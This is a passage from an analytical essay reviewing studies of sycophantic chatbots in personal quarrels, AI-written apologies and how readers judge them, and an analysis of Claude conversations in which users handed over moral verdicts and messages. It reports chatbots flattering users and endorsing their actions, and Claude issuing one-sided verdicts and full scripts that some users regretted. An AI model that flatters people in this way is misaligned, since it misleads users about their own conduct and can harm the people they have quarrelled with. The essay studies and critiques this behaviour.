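The effects are clearly smaller for real quarrels. People know far more about their own quarrel than about one they have read in a paragraph, and they have usually already made up their minds, so a chatbot is probably less able to change them. The difference in willingness to repair, which matters most to the sister, is about half a point.

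Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed these effects significantly. Similarly, in the laptop dilemma, people followed advice about as much whether they attributed it to a philosopher or a machine. Participants rated the supposed human as more trustworthy, but trusting the AI less did not protect them from its influence. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a follow-up with a similar result in its title, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were affected more, so people who consult a chatbot because they think it has no reason to take sides may be more susceptible.

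The paper also reports that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person after the AI disapproved, compared with 50% after it agreed. The earlier version of the paper describes the writing task only for the imagined quarrels, so the letters seem to have been addressed to fictional sisters-in-law rather than to people the participants had really fallen out with. The instructions also asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong" just after an AI reply had told them which it was, so some may simply have repeated that verdict.

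### The other person's side

Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreeable chatbots make people less willing to apologise because the chatbots leave out the other person's point of view. They had GPT-4o label every chatbot message from the live conversations, and two human experts checked a sample of the labels. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one, and fewer than 10% of its messages raised how that person might see things. The disapproving chatbot raised the other person's view much more often.

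A chatbot could plausibly do harm this way. The brother could spend eight rounds discussing whether he had meant well, how stressful the week had been and whether his sister once did the same to him, without ever returning to how she felt at the table. Taking her perspective is one of the five abilities he would otherwise have to use.

This evidence is indirect, though, because the labels describe what the chatbots wrote, and the researchers did not test whether participants thought less about the other person. The difference also follows almost automatically from the instructions, since a chatbot has to mention whoever got hurt to argue that the user behaved badly, but can defend the user without mentioning anyone else. A better test would add a chatbot that took the user's side and also described how the other person probably felt. If people who talked to it were as willing to apologise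 as those who talked to the disapproving chatbot, the likely cause of the agreeable chatbot's effect would be that it left out the other person's perspective.

### The chatbot that disapproved

The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant talked to either an agreeable chatbot or a disapproving one. The disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while staying polite. No group used a neutral chatbot or went without one, so the experiments show that agreement and disapproval have different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from each.

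In the live chat, the published percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right after talking to the agreeable chatbot and about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. The data don't show how they would have rated themselves if left alone. A rating of 5.1 would mean that the flattery did almost nothing and the criticism made people doubt themselves, while a rating of 4.3 would mean that nearly all of the effect came from flattery.

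Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. That is believable, because if the brother confesses what he did and the chatbot only suggests wording, he may conclude that it wasn't so bad. But a group that never used a chatbot would have avoided the problem.

The agreeable chatbot was realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, these models endorsed the users' actions at rates much closer to the agreeable chatbot's than to the disapproving one's. The live-chat experiment therefore compares something like an ordinary chatbot of 2025 with an unusually stern critic. This is useful to a designer who wants to know whether a sterner chatbot would leave people readier to apologise, but less useful to the brother, who wants to know whether he would do better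 not to ask a chatbot at all.

It is also unclear how many participants ought to have apologised. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately chose situations in which reasonable arguments could support either side, but the disapproving chatbot condemned everyone. A participant who had every right to keep her party small and left the chat determined to change her character had not necessarily judged the matter better than one who left feeling fine.

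### A neutral chatbot for comparison

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Cheng and Lee are among the co-authors, so partly the same team was improving on its own design. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. For the neutral chatbot, the model first wrote a reply without instructions about whose side to take, and a second pass then removed any language that validated the user.

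The most relevant result, which Ibrahim and colleagues report in a footnote, is that discussing a conflict once with the agreeable chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or to take that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. They had expected that it might. The study had 1,099 participants, so it should have been able to detect even a fairly small effect.

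This makes the proposed explanation for the *Science* results less convincing. The same paper reports that the agreeable chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice, so the other person does seem to get less attention in what it writes. But people apparently still thought about that person about as much as they would have after a neutral conversation. In the earlier experiments, the disapproving chatbot may have made people think about the other person more than they usually would. The brother already knows that his sister was at the table, and he may not forget it just because the chatbot doesn't mention her.

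The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. The footnote covers blame and perspective-taking, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they had been right and whether they should apologise. A man can see his sister's side and still decide, with a chatbot's encouragement, that she should call first. Comparing people's willingness to apologise after an agreeable and a neutral conversation about a real quarrel would settle most of the disagreement, but nobody has done this yet.

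*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gives a little more reason to expect a modest effect. The researchers made some chatbots considerably more sycophantic than normal, and even these did not polarise people's choices.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment of this kind. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, many of which involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

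By the end, people who used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their offline social lives than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small but statistically significant. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, felt about equally well understood by them, and scored the same on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. People who used the agreeable chatbot also did not come to think of themselves as better than the average person.

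The researchers think the agreeable chatbot raised people's standards. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI. With the agreeable chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. On this account, the brother would have got used to an adviser who never interrupts or gets bored, while his friends listened as well as before. But the causation could also run the other way, since people already disappointed in their friends may be more grateful to a chatbot.

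This result also lacks a baseline, because the satisfaction question was in the weekly surveys and the group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys. The agreeable chatbot may have lowered people's satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it, perhaps by showing them why their friends sometimes disagree with them. Satisfaction was also one of many secondary measures that the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance, so this result needs replication more than most of their others.

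In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their own views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. If the same holds for feeling in the right after a quarrel, a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found in their *Science* experiments came from disapproval lowering people's confidence. But in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, in which 391 people had a single conversation each, the agreeable chatbot got higher ratings than the neutral one for giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next.

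People felt less understood by the challenging chatbot than by the agreeable one, found it less helpful and were less inclined to follow its advice. Their general well-being over the three weeks did not differ by which of the three chatbots they used.

### Talking to other people afterwards

An agreeable chatbot might affect the quarrel indirectly, by making the brother less likely to discuss it with anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally consult about a problem, then had them discuss the problem with a chatbot first. After talking to the agreeable chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them, and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small.

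The effects could still matter if someone talks to the chatbot instead of the person who would have told him to apologise. In the three-week trial, people with the agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their preference for humans was 0.37 points smaller than among people with the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with others, but that measure can't show whether they had stopped discussing their quarrels with them.

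In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days about relationships, including repairing a strained one. They tested whether the chatbot's memory of personal details mattered, and found that changes in how close and useful the AI seemed came mainly from repeated use. They also found that asking an AI for advice can influence how willing people say they are to ask humans. But every group had a chatbot, so changes over the five days could partly reflect the daily discussions of relationships or the repeated surveys.

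### What people prefer

People like agreeable chatbots, and the two papers agree on this more than on any other result. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were about 13% more inclined to use the agreeable chatbot again. They also trusted its competence and integrity slightly more. In the earlier version of the paper, similar shares of people called the agreeable chatbot (7%) and the disapproving one (8%) objective or unbiased in their written comments.

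Since each participant used only one chatbot, those ratings might only reflect a dislike of being told off. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The agreeable chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

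Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants could enjoy sympathy but hardly had time to benefit from an argument. They were also choosing which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, and the brother might choose a different one if asked whose advice he would follow before calling his sister. Still, nearly half the participants chose a chatbot that did not flatter them, so a company that offered one would find plenty of users.

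Cheng and colleagues fear that market forces will keep chatbots sycophantic, because companies train models partly on users' ratings and agreeable models bring users back. Anthropic has studied user ratings of real conversations on a much larger scale, which is also relevant here. Meng adds in a letter, reported by Simanaitis, that making chatbots less sycophantic may also make them seem less empathetic and so lose users. In these experiments, however, a warm chatbot and a cold one had the same effect on people's judgment when they gave the same verdict, so a company could probably keep a chatbot's warm tone and change what it says.

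### Bad advice or a lost skill

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people judged a quarrel less well within minutes of getting a chatbot's advice about it. Participants answered without the chatbot's help, but only about that quarrel, so their answers don't show how well they would handle the next one.

In the footnoted study, Ibrahim and colleagues tested for the same kind of harm and found none on their two measures. They also found that people felt they had talked enough, which is closer to a loss of effort, though the effort is in talking to a friend rather than thinking the quarrel through. The closest evidence in either paper about a lasting loss of ability is that intellectual humility had not changed after three weeks. This is mildly reassuring, but humility is only one part of good judgment, and a change over years might not show up in three weeks.

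Both teams' subject nevertheless suggests the stronger claim that people will lose social skills. Stanford (2026) quotes Myra Cheng as worrying that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". The social psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that accompanied the study in *Science*. She told Scientific American that friction with other people is unpleasant but people learn from it, and that the more distorted feedback they get, the less they know how to navigate the real social world.

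Perry's argument is a version of Vallor's, but it concerns the loss of feedback rather than the loss of occasions for practice. Its strength depends on whether talking to a chatbot replaces friction with other people or only comes before it. The brother who consults a chatbot on Saturday night will still face his sister's anger on Sunday, and people in the three-week trial saw others as much as before. The loss would be greater for someone who took the chatbot's approval as a reason to let a friendship lapse, because the friend could no longer correct him. It could be greater still for a fifteen-year-old, who has had fewer such corrections, but these experiments tested only adults.

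Ibrahim and colleagues could have tested for a loss of skill by adding one more session a month later and asking participants to describe, without AI, a new disagreement and the other person's view of it. The trial already included a group without a chatbot for comparison.

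## Apologies written by AI

Suppose the brother accepts that he was wrong and asks an AI assistant only for help saying so. If he had first asked an agreeable chatbot who was to blame, the letter might have been grudging, but this one is sincere and well worded. His sister will read it as his own work, though the assistant wrote it. Whether that matters depends on what an apology is for.

### What an apology does

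*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) describes apologising as acknowledging harm, expressing responsibility and affirming the dignity of the person harmed. The philosopher Nick Smith set out a stricter ideal, the "categorical apology", in *I Was Wrong* (2008). The wrongdoer admits what he did, names the harm, accepts blame without excuses, regrets the act and commits to acting differently. Few real apologies do all of this, and many, such as those for stepping on someone's toe, don't need to.

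The brother would have to write that his sister told him about her job in confidence, that he told their parents anyway, and that the news was hers to tell. He would leave out the secret she once let slip. Once he admits what happened, she doesn't have to prove it. She can also stop wondering whether she overreacted, because he has taken the blame. His promise to keep her confidences gives her some reason to trust him again, though probably not soon.

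An assistant can word the admission and the promise in an apology, but only the person apologizing can feel the regret and keep the promise. A man who sends his sister a letter drafted by an assistant still admits the wrong it describes, much as a contract binds the person who signs it even if a lawyer wrote it. He has to read the letter properly, because if it says "I will always check with you before I share anything about your life" and he skims that line, his sister will expect him to keep a promise he hardly knows he made.

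Naming the harm is harder to classify. The draft might say that it must have been humiliating for her to sit through a discussion of her rent. If he had never thought of that but sees at once that it's true, the insight becomes his, much as Howell's account of moral advice allows. If he sends the line without taking it in, she will credit him with an understanding he lacks, and may discover the mistake the next time they talk. A draft might also say "I have thought a lot about what I did", which may be false even if the letter describes the dinner accurately.

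### Whether he owes her the effort

Many people feel that the brother should write the letter himself because writing it takes effort. They could mean that effort is good evidence of remorse, or that he owes her the effort itself.

Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar of the University of Michigan use signalling theory in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) to explain why effort counts as evidence. According to the theory, a signal is more believable when it requires effort or sacrifice, because people who don't mean it are less likely to make either. A handwritten note of apology is therefore better evidence of remorse than a text message. Generative AI makes a thoughtful letter almost effortless to write, so the reader can infer less about the sender from it. If that is the whole problem, the brother can solve it by giving his sister other evidence, such as driving two hours to see her or telling their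 parents in front of her that he should have kept quiet.

If a man owes his sister the effort of writing an apology, he wrongs her by sending one written by an assistant, even if she never finds out. To test whether effort matters only as evidence of remorse, suppose she can read his mind and sees that he is truly sorry. She needs no further evidence, but she might still be hurt that he had a machine write to her, which suggests that effort is more than evidence. But a fluent writer may produce a good apology in three minutes, and nobody thinks he owes his sister another hour of struggling for words.

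The most plausible view is that someone who apologizes owes the person he hurt some thought about what he did, and that the time he spends writing is a rough sign of that thought. An assistant could then polish the wording after he has thought it through, but many people do this kind of thinking by trying to write.

### Two apologies that readers recognised

*Their professors caught them cheating. They used AI to apologize* (Vigdor and Ziegler, October 2025) reports on an introductory data science course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Two professors, Karle Flanagan and Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, accused students of cheating and faking their attendance, and dozens emailed apologies. The professors noticed that the emails were identical, concluded that AI had written them, and confronted the class.

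A columnist in the student newspaper, The Daily Illini (2025), disputed part of this, pointing out that the published picture showed only about two dozen cropped emails and arguing that they had only the phrase "sincerely apologize" in common. A student who thought of that stock phrase himself would have looked as guilty as one who copied it from a chatbot. So the evidence that any particular student used AI is fairly weak, although dozens of such similar emails would be an odd coincidence.

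If the professors were right that AI wrote the emails, probably no single email would have revealed it. The emails looked suspicious because the professors could read them side by side. An apology should address what one person did to another, but these were apparently interchangeable. Sending emails they hadn't written would also have undermined the students' commitment to change, since they were apologising for faking their attendance.

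The use of AI is better established in a New Zealand case. A Christchurch woman burned down her rental property and assaulted first responders, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*. Her lawyer told the court about her letters of apology. Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to draft a letter to a judge expressing remorse, and recognised the results from her letters. This method can't reliably detect AI, because people also write formulaic letters to judges, but the defendant confirmed that he was right, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Christchurch District Court judge flags arsonist’s AI-generated apology*.

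Gilbert said that, as evidence of genuine remorse, "simply producing a computer-generated letter does not really take me anywhere", though he wasn't criticising her for using AI. ABA Journal reported in *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI to write apology letters* that he reduced her sentence by 5% for remorse, instead of the 10% her lawyer had requested, and sentenced her to 27 months in prison. The full 10% would have shortened her sentence by more than another month. But lawyers often ask for more than they get, so the reports don't show what reduction she would have received for a letter in her own words.

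The judge treated the effort behind an apology purely as evidence of remorse, which makes sense because he had to estimate the defendant's remorse and was not a victim himself. The first responders she assaulted might reasonably have wanted more from her than evidence of remorse.

### When readers see signs of AI

Bolin Cao of Shenzhen University and Zhenming Li of Cardiff Business School tested a situation much like the one in Illinois in two preregistered experiments, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. Lee (2026) summarises them in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean essay on why AI-written apologies seem less sincere. In one experiment, 546 people imagined being instructors who had received an apology from a student. In the other, 561 people imagined being teachers reading a thank-you letter. Most participants were Chinese university students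 aged 18 to 24.

The messages carried a clear cue that AI was involved, an ambiguous cue, or no cue. Readers rated messages with cues as less sincere, and clear cues lowered the ratings more than ambiguous ones. Excluding variation explained by other factors in the analysis, the cues accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for apologies and 9% for thanks. These are medium to large effects by the usual conventions in psychology.

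Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message, even when it contained no cue of AI use. Their suspicion lowered their ratings of the message's sincerity and, in the experiment on thanks, made them less willing to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this the "sequential replicant effect". If it occurs outside the laboratory, people who write their own apologies will seem less sincere because other people use AI. But these participants were judging imaginary students, and a sister who has known the brother for forty years has better ways of telling whether he means it.

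Other researchers have mostly found the same penalty. Scott Claessens and colleagues found that people tolerate AI help with code or a daily schedule but judge it harshly in love letters, apologies and wedding vows, according to an article from the University of Guelph. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which a fictitious company apologised for a data breach. Readers thought the statement less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the company had produced it with ChatGPT's help. This is a little surprising, because few people think chief executives write their own press releases. Readers may associate AI with not caring, regardless of who they think would otherwise have written the statement.

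The penalty may also be worse for apologies than for hostile messages. Dunn (2026) reported in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* that people question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. If the brother had used a chatbot to write both an angry text and the apology for it, his sister might believe the anger but doubt the apology.

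How much help the sender had may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (2023), Glikson and Asscher found that apologies seemed no less authentic when the sender had used only one of three available AI tools. They suggest that limited help keeps the final wording close to what the sender meant. However, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages written entirely by AI and for those people had written with its help. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports an experiment that found no measurable penalty for messages labelled as AI-assisted. But the participants were mainly university students in science and technology, who may be more used to AI than most people, and an ordinary text message requires less of its sender than an apology does.

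### When nobody tells the reader

Most of these experiments told readers about the AI or hinted at it, but the brother's sister would get a letter that didn't mention AI. Zhu and Molnar compared readers who were told how a message was written with readers who weren't. In November 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, whatever the researchers told participants.

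Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, thoughtfulness and diligence. The table shows the average ratings on a scale where zero is the overall average and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| What the researchers said about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Alex may have written it, or AI may have | 0.13 |
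| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Readers who knew that AI had written the email thought far worse of Alex. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the average reader in that group rated Alex lower than about 95% of those who believed Alex had written every word. One participant who imagined being thanked by Alex said they would be hurt that he was too lazy to thank them himself. But readers who had no information about how the email was written rated Alex no differently from those who believed it was his own work.

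Zhu and Molnar call this blissful ignorance, and point out that 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the past two weeks. But this figure doesn't show that readers were wrong to trust a particular email. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix one message a week counts towards the 46%, although they write nearly all their messages themselves. Zhu and Molnar estimate from the ratings that readers who knew AI might have been involved saw about a one in five chance that it had written the email. The true chance that an email was written entirely by AI and sent without changes could be lower than that.

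The stronger evidence that readers didn't suspect AI comes from those who heard nothing about it. If they had thought there was even a one-in-five chance that AI had written the email, they should have rated Alex somewhat lower, and they didn't. This is an inference from the ratings, because the researchers never asked them whether they suspected AI.

In an article for the University of Michigan, Molnar describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 participants read messages, including an emailed apology. Most didn't consider that AI might have written them. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* quotes him as saying that people don't want AI-generated apologies "no matter how polished they are", and that sending one may feel like a betrayal.

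Readers may not stay this trusting. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, ratings fell when readers got a brief description of chatbots and a reminder that AI might have written the email. In Cao and Li's, a 90-second video raised suspicion. More people will get such reminders as stories like the one from Illinois circulate, or when a friend sends them something that doesn't sound like him.

### The incentive to keep quiet

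These results give the brother a reason to hide the assistant's work. On Zhu and Molnar's scale, an AI-written email that nobody asks about gets as much goodwill as one written by a person, and disclosure lowers goodwill by well over a standard deviation. Lee reports Glikson and Asscher's finding that disclosing the use of AI did not repair the damage to an apology, though the brother may believe that honesty would make up for some of it. Lee also reports that participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues said disclosure was important, then gave lower ratings to messages whose senders had disclosed.

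People who use AI may lose more trust if they are found out than if they admit it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 people in total, on the use of AI at work. According to Lee's summary, trust fell when people admitted using AI, and fell most when someone else exposed them. Whether hiding it preserves more trust therefore depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose the brother would lose twice as much of his sister's trust if she found out as he would if he told her. If he cares only about trust, he does better on average by keeping quiet as long as the chance that she finds out is below one half. If he would lose ten times as much, the chance has to be below one in ten.

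A job applicant writing to a stranger probably runs little risk of being found out. The brother's risk is higher because his sister knows how he writes and may one day ask him what a sentence meant. He also has more to lose, because he is apologising for mishandling private information, and she may find it hard to accept that he typed the whole story into a chatbot and hid that from her as well.

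People seem uneasy about using AI to write personal messages but do it anyway. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park for people's AI secrets. One person had used AI to write a breakup text, and another a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's 80th birthday. Because the box asked for secrets, it would attract people who felt guilty, so it can't show how common the practice or the guilt is. But Danielle Hass, a consumer researcher at Kennesaw State University, also found guilt in experiments with written scenarios. Participants felt guilty mainly because using AI seemed dishonest, and those who had used it before felt as guilty as those who hadn't.

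In the same report, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests that people who would be uncomfortable telling their partner that AI wrote their wedding vows shouldn't use it for them. This rule usefully excludes the cases in which people are most tempted to hide AI's involvement. It would also exclude some harmless help, since people can be embarrassed about things that wrong nobody, such as needing a spelling checker.

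### People who struggle with words

Tai and Claessens both told the Associated Press that using AI may be justified for couples who don't share a native language and for people with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* makes a similar case for people who find writing messages difficult or stressful.

This defence is strongest for a writer who already knows what he wants to say. If the brother were dyslexic, he could dictate that he had broken a confidence and was ashamed of it, and let the assistant produce clean sentences. He would still have noticed the harm, imagined how his sister felt and judged what he owed her. Spelling is not part of moral skill, and his sister would get a letter closer to his meaning than anything he could have typed. Glikson and Asscher's finding on limited help suggests that she might not mind much.

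Writers working in a second language may also be unable to tell whether the draft is right. An assistant might turn a plain "I was wrong" into something that sounds grovelling or cold to a native speaker. Writers can reduce this risk by asking for a literal translation back into their own language, although the translation often loses the tone.

Without an AI assistant, an anxious man who owes his sister an apology may not apologise at all. She might well prefer a letter he had help with to three months of silence. But he may also be avoiding the practice he needs most, especially if he starts to believe that he can't apologise without help. It would take several apologies to tell whether the assistant gets him started or keeps him dependent, and nobody has followed anxious writers for that long. Some people have also regretted sending messages that an AI assistant drafted for them, so his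 relief at the time may be a poor guide to whether the help was good for him.

### Testing the sender

Apart from Hass's work on guilt, these experiments measured how other people react to the sender. They usually kept the message the same and changed what people believed about who wrote it. This design isolates the effect of that belief, but it can't show how an AI-written apology compares with the clumsier one the same person would have written alone, or whether using AI changes anyone's ability to apologise.

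A small experiment could test whether people who let AI write an apology skip thinking it through. Researchers would recruit people who owe someone an apology and randomly assign half to write it themselves and half to have an assistant write it. Two days later, the researchers would phone the participants and ask them to recall, without looking at the letter, what harm they had named and what they had promised to do. If those who used the assistant remembered much less, they had probably signed the letter without thinking it through.

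To test for a lasting loss of skill, the researchers would need a longer trial. For six months, one group would have an assistant that wrote whole apologies, another would have an assistant that corrected only spelling and grammar, and a third would have neither. After a month without assistants, everyone would write an apology for the same invented wrong, such as forwarding a colleague's private message, and then deliver it in person to an actor playing the colleague. The actor would respond freely. Neither the actor nor the scorers would know who had been in which group. The scorers could use Smith's list to check whether each writer named the harm, accepted the blame and said what would change. Because everyone would write this apology without AI, the penalty for using AI couldn't distort the scores.

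If people whose assistant had written whole apologies did worse than people with no assistant, that would be evidence of deskilling or, among the young, of never-skilling. If people who had help only with spelling and grammar did as well as those with no assistant, the case for helping dyslexic and second-language writers would be stronger. The researchers should also count how many real apologies each person made during the six months. An assistant that got people to apologise twice as often would benefit those they had hurt and give the senders more practice at facing a reaction, even if their letters got worse.

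The main practical difficulty is that most people seldom owe anyone a serious apology, perhaps only once or twice in six months. Hotel managers answer complaints every day, so they would show an effect much sooner, but an apology to a guest for a cold shower is quite different from the one the brother owes his sister.

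## What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show about delegated decisions

Serious apologies are hard to study in experiments because a participant might not owe one for months, but the company behind a popular chatbot has records of people asking for this kind of help every day. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer service, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the team had data that outsiders rarely get and an interest in how the results looked.

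### How models rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user meant harm. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the total, on scales from none to severe and described what happened in them. The researchers' software then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group.

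The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", in which people end up with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the ratings measure only the potential for disempowerment in each conversation.

One scale covers users who hand over value judgments, such as who behaved badly, and another covers those who hand over value-laden actions, such as what to write to an ex. The table gives an example of each level, adapted from the instructions to the rating model.

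| Level | Handing over a value judgment | Handing over an action |
|---|---|---|
| None | Someone asks whether to confront a friend, and the assistant asks what matters most to them in the friendship | Someone asks for help thinking through a hard talk with a partner, then chooses an approach |
| Mild | Someone who stopped replying after three dates asks once whether that was wrong, and the assistant says yes | Someone asks which of three texts to a friend sounds best, then combines two of them |
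| Moderate | Over eight messages about a sister's wedding, someone keeps asking whether they were wrong or selfish | Over 12 messages, someone asks whether to text, what to say and how long to wait before replying |
| Severe | Someone asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person | Over more than 60 messages, the assistant writes someone's dating profile, their messages and scripts for vulnerable moments |

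If the brother asked once who was in the wrong at dinner and got a firm verdict, the exchange would probably count as mild. His apology could count as moderate, because the instructions put personal messages written with little input from the user at that level. But if he wrote that he had done nothing wrong and Claude agreed, the exchange would not register on the value-judgment scale, since he had already made the judgment himself. The scale therefore misses much of the flattery that makes people less willing to apologise in experiments.

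To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. On a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe", so the 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. The ratings for actions were among the less accurate. A separate test suggested that the first model wrongly discards about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as precise.

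Anthropic (2026) later described another problem with the tool used for this analysis. Small changes in how researchers word a question can cause the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

### How often people hand decisions over

Anthropic's own summary of the paper gives these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations.

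| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Both severe rates lie between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At those rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, people would hand over value judgments to a severe degree in about 48,000 of them and actions to a severe degree in about 17,000.

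About 40% of the conversations in these averages were about computer programming, which carried very little risk. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of any topic, with about 8% of conversations having moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion. (The chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%.) The 8% includes conversations that might only have given someone false beliefs, so the share in which people handed over a judgment or an action can be no higher.

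Most users seem to stay in charge. Anthropic let a Stanford research group, the Social and Language Technologies Lab, study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic reports that in nearly three-quarters of them, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it wrote instead of using it word for word. That result covers every kind of task, however, so someone who rewrites half of a marketing plan may still send his wife a message exactly as Claude wrote it.

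### Scripts, verdicts and regret

When people delegated actions to Claude, it most often wrote a complete script, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of severe cases, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to someone they were dating. Claude supplied the wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users sent each message with few or no changes and came back for the next one, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges.

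When people delegated value judgments, they mostly asked for verdicts on somebody else. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users whom to block or leave, and in some disputes divided the blame by percentage. Users in family quarrels asked whether they had been selfish or still owed a relative anything, and some decided to cut off contact based on the answers. Users seldom pushed back. Anthropic emphasises that users had asked for these verdicts and scripts, so Claude was not steering reluctant people.

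Some of the verdicts may have been right. A woman whose husband frightens her may need someone to say plainly that his behaviour is abusive. The rating model could not verify whether it was, and Claude had heard only one side. A high rating on this scale therefore shows that someone relied heavily on Claude's moral judgment, but doesn't show that the judgment was bad.

The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted against their own values. The rating model flagged a conversation only if there was evidence that the user had done something because of Claude and then regretted or resented it. It flagged 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. One summary describes about 50 cases in which people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had written or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't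 me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients blocked or rejected them. The researchers describe these quotations, which come from model-written summaries, as illustrative and not verbatim.

The true number of regretted messages is probably higher, because people who regret a text have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But the 0.018% also includes people who regretted using Claude so much, regardless of what they had sent. There is also no comparison figure for texts people wrote themselves, many of which they regret too. Someone whose ex blocks him may mainly regret being blocked.

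Regret is also weak evidence that someone has lost a skill. To recognise that a message "wasn't me", a person has to compare it with what they would have said, which takes some of the judgment they handed over. Someone who had lost that judgment might send the same message and notice nothing wrong. The people who complained may therefore have kept more of their judgment than some of those who answered "perfect, I'll send this".

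### What users rated highly

When people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one of Claude's replies, Anthropic receives the conversation and keeps it for longer than usual. Sharma and colleagues had the same models rate 563,612 of these conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, but well below average where users showed regret about an action.

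This suggests that people like handing over decisions until something goes wrong, but timing could also have contributed to the higher ratings. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.6% in the last, and the conversations of concern became more common too. These conversations would therefore have got better ratings than the average for the whole period even if users had liked them no more than other conversations from the same month. The researchers report that the pattern held across topics, but they don't mention adjusting for the month.

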